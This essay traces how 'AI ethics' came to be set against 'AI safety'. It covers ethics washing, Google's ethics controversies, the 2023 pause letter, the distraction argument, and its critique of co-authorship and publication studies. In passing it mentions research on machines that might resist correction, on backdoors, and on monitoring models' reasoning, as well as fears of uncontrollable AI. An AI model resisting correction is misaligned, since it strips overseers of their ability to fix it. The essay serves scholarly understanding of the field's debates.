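The Oxford philosopher Brent Mittelstadt thought the apparent consensus was premature. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, starts from the resemblance between the AI principles and four that doctors have used for decades: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. He argues that these work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks:

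- Doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and have a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. A company's developers work for its shareholders, and the people a system affects may want something quite different.
- Medicine has a long professional history, in which scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study led to more exact rules. Nobody has worked out in comparable detail what it means to be a good AI developer.
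- Ethics committees, professional boards and precedents turn medical principles into decisions about cases. AI developers have no method that they know to work, and must decide for themselves what "fair" requires.
- A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise. The main computing associations can only expel a member, who can go on writing software.

Hospitals and drug companies also need to make money, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation keeps them from putting money before patients. That seems right, but it means that much of the difference between medicine and AI comes down to law. He says that if AI ethics led to a legal framework with clear duties towards users, the principles would have succeeded. He also proposes independent audits, licences for developers of high-risk systems such as facial recognition for the police, and an ethics of AI businesses as well as of individual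 engineers.

Some experimental evidence supported his doubts. For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM's code of ethics, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

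Everyone then read 11 short cases, most adapted from real dilemmas, and chose between two actions or answered "unsure". In one case, the developer could copy company data onto a personal drive to work at home, or stay late at the office. Among the students, 27 of the 29 who had seen the code of ethics chose to stay late, as did 32 of the 34 who had not. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between those who had seen the code and those who had not on any case, for students or professionals.

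This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a modest effect. In a case about collecting user data, 15 of 34 students without the code chose the first option, against 8 of 29 with it. The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested what the code adds to that message. Nobody enforced the code. Mittelstadt cites a review of research on professional behaviour which found that codes have an effect when an organisation enforces them and makes them part of its culture. A more promising finding was that none of the students who recognised a case based on Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests would have built it. Those who did not mention the scandal were significantly more willing. Developers may learn more from a scandal than from a list of values, though the two groups of students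 may also have differed in other ways.

### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

Other critics suspected that principles were never meant to bind anyone. They accused organisations of ethics washing, or using talk of ethics to look responsible or to put off binding rules. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the term to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge that May. Wagner describes a panel at which a member of DeepMind's ethics team insisted that the company was ethical, while blaming the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data with DeepMind without a legal basis. He also asks why the European Commission wanted ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights when it could apply the charter itself.

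Wagner did not want to give up on ethics, and he proposed six tests for telling a serious framework from a superficial one. Few of the principles documents would pass all six. A serious framework should involve the people affected early and regularly, allow independent oversight, explain how decisions are made, justify its choice of values, leave human rights in place, and state what happens when its commitments conflict with the law.

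The best-known accusation of ethics washing came from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the Commission's expert group. In slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) defined the term as cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, he and a colleague from the online retailer Zalando had the task of drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit. The final guidelines contained no non-negotiable red lines. Metzinger called the result "industry-dominated" and counted only four philosophers in the group.

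Companies supplied 23 of the 52 members, universities 19 and civil society 10, so if industry dominated, it did so through influence rather than numbers. In an op-ed that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* excerpts, Metzinger called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also the best in the world. He had a professional interest, since he wanted 12.5 per cent of the investment to go to a European ethics hub and a network of universities. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician outside the group who writes about existential risk, had worked with him on passages that were later dropped. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shares Metzinger's disappointment and endorses the remark about "ethical white-washing".

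Later events count against the strongest form of this charge, at least in Europe. In 2024 the EU adopted its AI Act, which sets binding rules and bans some practices, including some kinds of social scoring. The Act's preamble cites the 2019 guidelines. The guidelines evidently did not prevent regulation, but they may have delayed it, which Metzinger's definition also covers.

In the United States, Rodrigo Ochigame, who had spent 14 months in an AI ethics research group at the MIT Media Lab, took the accusation further in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019). The article distinguishes three policies towards a technology: no legal regulation, mild rules that require technical adjustments, and restrictions or bans. Technology companies could accept voluntary principles or mild rules, and on Ochigame's account, talk of "ethical AI", in the later sense, helped them keep restrictions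 off the agenda. Microsoft, for example, lobbied for bias tests on facial recognition while several American cities were banning their own agencies from using it.

Ochigame's best evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which five large technology companies founded in 2016. In late 2018 its staff drafted a statement on a Californian law that would expand the use of risk scores like COMPAS in deciding whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and others at the Media Lab opposed the scores altogether, but the draft treated them mainly as a technical problem. Ito complained privately that the Partnership would "water down stuff we try to say". The final statement mentioned that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone without an individual hearing.

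In this episode, corporate partners softened a position on one law, which does not support Ochigame's larger claim that a corporate lobby "conjured" the field. The FAT/ML workshops began before the Partnership, and Ochigame concedes that research on fair algorithms goes back to at least 2012 and that some later work is useful. A finding of bias can also help people who want a ban. Still, companies paid for much of the research, including through sponsorship of FAT*, and even a sponsor that doesn't dictate the answers can influence which questions people ask.

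By 2020 the word "ethics" had become suspect enough to need defending. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agreed that companies were using ethics as a cover for self-regulation, but argued that their critics were making a related mistake. She calls it "ethics bashing" when people treat moral philosophy as nothing more than ethics boards and corporate codes. For Bietti, ethics is a way of inquiring into which policies are better, including whether to choose self-regulation or law. This is a good point, since anyone who condemns ethics washing is making a moral judgement. But it defends ethics as a subject and does little to defend the boards and codes.

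### Google and its ethicists

DeepMind's founders insisted on an internal ethics board when Google bought the company in 2014. Google never published the membership, but Asaro reports that Nick Bostrom was on it and infers that the board dealt mostly with advanced AI and its long-term threats. He finds this focus ironic because Google's main business was advertising based on people's data, which the board probably did not discuss.

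On 26 March 2019, Google announced an eight-member external council to advise it on AI ethics. The members included Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and the head of a drone company. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against James, citing her statements on transgender people and immigrants. One member resigned, and Google cancelled the council on 4 April, before it had met.

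Google also had an Ethical AI research team, which Margaret Mitchell had founded and led with Timnit Gebru. In 2020 Gebru and Mitchell co-wrote, with others, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had objected and why, and said she would arrange a date to leave if it could not meet them. In early December, while she was on holiday, Google ended her employment with immediate effect.

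Gebru said that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, told staff that she had resigned and that the company had accepted. He said the authors had allowed only a day for internal review and had ignored relevant research, such as work on making models more efficient. Google also objected to an email in which Gebru told colleagues that the company's diversity efforts were pointless. Both sides agreed that she had set conditions and that Google chose the date, so the dispute is partly about whether a conditional offer to leave is a resignation. In ordinary usage, Gebru has the better case, because she had not yet agreed on a date or left.

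Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021. It said she had broken its security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The following month FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship of that year's conference.

News reports on these departures made "AI ethicist" familiar to many people who had never heard of FAccT. Journalists and press officers were already using "ethicist" loosely. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Principles are no guarantee of ethical AI, says Oxford ethicist* (2019) calls Mittelstadt an ethicist in its headline but an expert in data ethics in its text. Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* introduces its authors as "two ethicists" of the Commission's expert group.

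Some people took the label as a job title. Mitchell became chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose name does not include "ethics". Asaro, who helped establish robot ethics, thinks "AI ethics" may be "a misnomer", because many of the problems concern justice in society rather than individual conduct. The job title also attracts ridicule. One of Ochigame's former colleagues recalled the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defining an ethicist as someone "who has a problem with whatever you have in your mind". Critics of the companies complain instead that hired ethicists object too little. Biopolitical Philosophy's August 2026 blog post *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* accuses technology companies of hiring ethicists for "rubber-stamping their latest project", a description that does not fit the cases of Gebru and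 Mitchell well.

### "Responsible AI" and official usage to 2026

Governments kept using the older label. In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. It is not binding, but it says that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The document is mostly about people, but it also takes up the old question of machines' standing, saying that states should not give AI systems legal personality.

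Companies increasingly preferred "responsible AI". The phrase was already in the titles of several documents in Jobin and colleagues' review, including those of the consultancies Accenture and PwC. Jobin and colleagues observed that hardly anyone defined it. On 18 February 2021, the day before it dismissed Mitchell, Google announced a new centre for responsible AI, led by Marian Croak, that took in the Ethical AI team. Microsoft disbanded its ethics and society team in 2023 but kept its Office of Responsible AI.

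Stanford University's *AI Index*, an annual collection of statistics on the field, made the same change. It called its chapter on bias and related problems "Technical AI Ethics" in 2022 and 2023, and "Responsible AI" in 2024 and 2025. One can only guess why. "Responsible" suggests procedures that a company can put in place, whereas "ethical" raises the question of whether it should build the product at all. The newer name also avoids confusion with machines that make moral decisions.

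"AI ethics" remains in official use, mainly at conferences, international bodies and research institutes. The AIES conference has kept its name, and UNESCO held a global forum on the ethics of AI in Bangkok in June 2025. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published six volumes of its *State of AI Ethics Report* between June 2020 and February 2022, a seventh in November 2025 and an eighth in November 2026.

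The American government has lately chosen the word "safety" rather than "ethics". According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and until then it is hard to tell how much of the work of an ethics or responsible AI team the new safety teams will do.

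## How "AI ethics" came to be set against "AI safety" (2018 to 2026)

The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety began under other names. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute described two groups of experts (Baum, 2016). One wanted to act at once against superintelligent computers, even if these were centuries away. The other found that fear speculative and preferred to deal with existing AI. Baum thought the two sides might have more in common than they realised, because some actions would address both kinds of threat. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) named the groups "futurists" and "presentists". He suggested instead distinguishing people who develop AI for its intellectual interest from people who want it to benefit society, which would have put most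 futurists and presentists on the same side.

Other academics also wanted to end the split. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), called the split a mistake because the two sets of problems are connected in many ways. Prunkl and Whittlestone, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), argued that the distinction combines four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. The answers can differ within a single case. For example, if a government used today's facial recognition to suppress protest for fifty years, the technology would be near-term but the harm would be long-term.

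Both sides had reasons to dislike the old terms "short-term" and "long-term". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas observe in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) that bias and discrimination will not go away soon, and calling these problems "short-term" can make the people who study them sound short-sighted. On the safety side, a founding research director of Britain's AI safety institute complains in an undated post, *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, that "long-term" assumed existential risk was far off.

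"AI ethics" and "AI safety" were not yet opposing labels in 2020. Prunkl and Whittlestone called the whole area "AI ethics and society". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of their paper, in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, described a split within "the AI Ethics community" and listed race relations among the long-term concerns. In the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020), Francis Rhys Ward described two communities that both used the name "AI safety". One consisted of engineers who test autonomous vehicles and similar systems, and the other worried about AI smarter than people. Ward mentioned AI ethics only at the end, as a separate set of challenges.

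### From Aaronson's lecture to the pause letter

The contrast was explicit by November 2022, when Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, lectured to a student club for effective altruism. This movement tries to use evidence to do the most good and has put much of its effort into preventing an AI catastrophe. Aaronson's *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022) described AI ethics and AI alignment as "two communities that despise each other". He said that the first worried about racist AI and greedy companies and the second about a superintelligence that kills everyone, though he admitted that he was "radically" oversimplifying. He added that AI ethics people were almost all on the political left, while alignment people were often centrists or libertarians. He gave no evidence for this, but it fits the few replies that Laufer and colleagues received from FAccT's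 members.

Aaronson had worked on the subject for only five months and said he had had to learn about the hostility, so he evidently did not invent the division. He wanted a single scientific field to cover the whole range of worries, and he called that field "AI safety".

Two days after he posted the lecture, and on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, Timnit Gebru attacked "AI safety" by name in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022). She wrote mainly about its funding. Anthropic, which called itself an AI safety company, had raised $704 million the year before, and she wrote that most of it came from billionaires connected with effective altruism. A forthcoming safety workshop at NeurIPS, the conference formerly called NIPS, offered $100,000 in prizes for the best papers, an amount she had not seen in any academic discipline. She argued that research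 priorities follow such funding, and that trying to build "beneficial" general intelligence had set off a race to release harmful language models.

Gebru's article is good evidence that rich donors were shaping a research field. It is weaker evidence that they caused the harms she lists, because some of the products she cites came from Meta and Stability AI, which had ordinary commercial reasons to release them. Gebru did not present herself as representing a rival field, and the phrase "AI ethics" does not appear in the article.

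The argument reached a much larger public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The open letter, eventually signed by more than 30,000 people, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It also asked about propaganda and lost jobs, and called for independent audits, liability for harm and watermarks on synthetic media. Its evidence for AI's risks included "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper at the centre of Gebru's departure from Google.

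DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published within days of the letter calling for an AI pause, argues that the harms of "so-called AI" are already occurring and follow from the acts of people and corporations. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported that the researchers agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, some of which they had proposed in 2021, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't ..."

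The word "ignoring" was unfair, because the letter mentions propaganda, job losses and liability. The objection to its emphasis was still reasonable. A pause in training makes sense if the danger comes from powerful digital minds, but it would not stop companies from using existing systems badly.

### People who refused the division

Many writers on the subject rejected the choice between the two names. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (Science, 2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson criticised the technical agenda of AI safety but kept the name, and called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies AI together with the institutions and people around it. Bristow and colleagues (AIES, 2024) described AI ethics and AI safety as overlapping communities. They argued that the names are misleading as labels for two sides, because concern for future generations is itself an ethical position and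 a biased police system is unsafe for the people it misidentifies.

Another way to reject the division is to treat one field as part of the other. *Thoughts on AI safety* (2023) lists AI ethics as a subfield of AI safety, alongside quality control, security and alignment. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines safety as preventing or reducing any harm from AI, so work on bias and privacy fully counts as safety work. In 2020 the Montreal institute had instead treated long-term research as part of AI ethics.

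The broad use of "safety" did not satisfy everyone. At the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris said that governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and vulnerable groups. Chen (2023) still objected in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that her speech tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". Even if a definition of safety includes discrimination, the people who study discrimination may not get any say over budgets or rules.

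### The distraction argument

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, identify the distraction argument as one of two tensions that limit collaboration. It says that attention to existential risk comes at the expense of people whom AI already harms, and it needs three premises:

1. Attention, money and skilled people are limited.
2. Existential risk takes them from work on present harms, rather than from something else.
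3. Present harms have the stronger claim to them.

Resources are limited in a given year, although the total can grow. It is much less certain that work on existential risk takes them from work on present harms. Some of the donors Gebru named gave money because they feared an AI catastrophe, and without that fear they might have paid for malaria nets instead of fairness research. A trade-off is more plausible for companies and governments. Lazar and Nelson noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with current products, and that Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. These examples suggest a trade-off, but technology companies were cutting many kinds of jobs at the time.

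Those who give present harms priority argue that these harms are documented and fall mostly on people with little power. The best reply is that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before one can safely ignore it. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to a 2023 Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", relies on this principle. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. Critics answer that nobody has evidence for such a probability.

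Bristow and colleagues think that one of the root disagreements is arguably over uncontrollable AI, which people on the ethics side consider a negligible risk for the foreseeable future and people on the safety side do not. Some of the confidence on the ethics side rested on a low opinion of the technology. Language models have progressed enough that "spicy autocorrect" now seems a poor description of them, though this progress does not by itself show that people will lose control of them.

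Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the argument on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned participants to read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risk, immediate harms or benefits, or none at all. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content.

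Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The headlines about existential risk did raise the rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
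|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

(The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses.)

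Only the May result for impact suggests distraction, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. The experiments are fairly good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people care less about bias or job losses.

The results provide little evidence about the premise on resources. Participants could rate both dangers highly, but a foundation with one grant must choose between them. The participants were also members of the public who answered soon after reading, not ministers, editors or research directors who had heard about existential risk for years. Testing whether money moved would require tracking budgets and appointments and comparing them with what would have happened otherwise.

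### Turning justice into engineering

Roytburg and Miller call the other tension the "Scoping Argument". The complaint, from the safety side, is that engineers can find it hard to act on a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" without knowing what to change in a model's design or training. It has some merit, since a developer who learns that a hiring program reflects historical inequality still has to decide whether to change the data, alter the threshold or abandon the program.

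But much research on harms is specific. *Gender Shades* gave companies error rates that they could reduce, and Raji and colleagues set out an audit step by step. When the research doesn't lead to a technical change, the remedy may lie elsewhere, for example in a right to appeal or better pay for the people who label data. It would be unreasonable to reject these remedies because they can't be built into a training pipeline.

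The safety side has the same difficulty with its terms. Bristow and colleagues point out that "alignment" leaves open whether an AI should follow people's goals, their interests or their stated preferences, and whose preferences count when they conflict. An engineer can measure how well a model satisfies its human raters, but the value of that measurement depends on the choice of raters and questions. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* proposes to extend safety work to these issues by studying AI systems as parts of larger social systems.

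### Counting co-authors

If the two camps exist, they should be visible in who works with whom. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its number of keywords from both lists. Papers that scored 1 were "pure" safety, those that scored 0 were "pure" ethics, and the rest were "mixed". They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

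Roytburg and Miller then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. They report that 83.1 per cent of the links connect people in the same camp, a measure network researchers call homophily.

The keyword lists make the camps look more definite than they are. "Explainability", "AI transparency" and "testing" count as safety, while "transparency", "deepfakes" and "machine ethics" count as ethics. A researcher who explains loan decisions to rejected applicants could easily receive a safety score. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent were mixed, meaning they used both vocabularies, while 27 per cent were pure safety and 22 per cent pure ethics.

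The 83.1 per cent cannot be, as Roytburg and Miller describe it, the share of collaborations between authors who are "exclusively focused" on one field. Co-authors both take on their paper's keywords, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have a paper in common. If the calculation covered only pure authors, the result would have to be 100 per cent.

In the other published figures, links within the camp make up 73.5 per cent of those involving safety authors and 68.2 per cent of those involving ethics authors. For every 100 links between the camps, that means about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, and 491 out of 591 is 83.1 per cent. The numbers fit exactly if every author in the calculation belongs to one of two groups. The calculation must therefore have assigned at least some mixed authors to a camp, presumably the one whose keywords they used more.

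About five in six links join people who lean the same way. The pattern is real, but the method exaggerates it because co-authors get part of their scores from the same papers. Two people who wrote all their papers together would have identical scores whatever they thought about AI. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels as a check, but this does not remove the effect. A better test would score each co-author only on papers written without the other.

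They also conclude that communication between the camps depends on a few people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers, and found that 88.1 per cent of these chains pass through the best-connected 5 per cent of authors. But when they kept the same network and assigned the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a general feature of scientific collaboration, that a few people are very well connected, rather than from a division between ethics and safety.

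A chain of co-authors no more than five steps long connects 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety researchers and 16.9 per cent of pairs from opposite camps, but only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers. This suggests one fairly connected safety community and a much looser collection of people who study harms, rather than two compact camps.

### Comparing what they publish

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the content of the papers instead. They counted all 1,770 papers from FAccT and AIES as AI ethics. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so they assembled 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. This method avoids sorting papers by keyword, but it counts every AIES paper as ethics, including the 2018 paper on machines that might resist correction.

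The ethics and safety papers differ in vocabulary and methods. "Injustice", "recourse" and "facial recognition" are typical of the ethics papers, and "catastrophic", "backdoor" and "out-of-distribution" of the safety papers. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor the written reasoning of language models, a method Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not find in the ethics papers.

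One of them also read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three kinds of risk and up to three remedies. Both fields studied many of the same problems, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and deliberate misuse, but often for different purposes. Ethics researchers mostly want explanations of opaque models so that people can hold someone responsible when a system fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure.

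Before sorting the papers by hand, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close these lists were. Safety and ethics papers have become more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that part of this may come from AI writing tools, which make scientific prose more uniform. Another possible cause is that safety researchers now work on products with millions of users. According to *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, racial and gender bias were major targets of early safety work on language models.

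The two studies are compatible, because people can write about the same problems without writing papers together, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study who collaborates with whom. They also assumed two fields from the start, for convenience, so their results cannot show that two is the right number.

### Joint names

Some campaigners tried to combine the two sets of concerns soon after the pause letter. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a letter on "present harms and emerging threats" that called for three US policies to address both.

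Political opponents have given the two sides another reason to cooperate. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* complains that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, lump safety people in with ethicists, while ethicists lump them in with accelerationists. The post also accuses the Trump administration and technology interests of equating "AI safety" with "wokeness" to dismiss concerns about both unemployment and extinction. Its author belongs to the safety side, but the word "safety" has become less attractive to governments. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

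The most direct attempt to join the names is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which holds an annual conference for both fields. Roytburg and Miller published their study in its proceedings in July 2026. They praised the association for bringing the fields together, but noted in the earlier version of the study that the association's call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

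In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked 93 researchers about studies with human participants, such as interviews and experiments. They recruited most of the researchers through that year's IASEAI conference. They use the joint name "AI Safety & Ethics" and group researchers into four areas (technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative) instead of two camps. Technical researchers tended to value human studies less and to collaborate less across disciplines, although several of those interviewed criticised their own field's habit of reducing complicated harms to a single score. People who attend a joint conference are probably more open to the other side than most, but the division found among them was about methods. It would put a mathematician who studies fairness on the same side as an engineer who studies loss of control.
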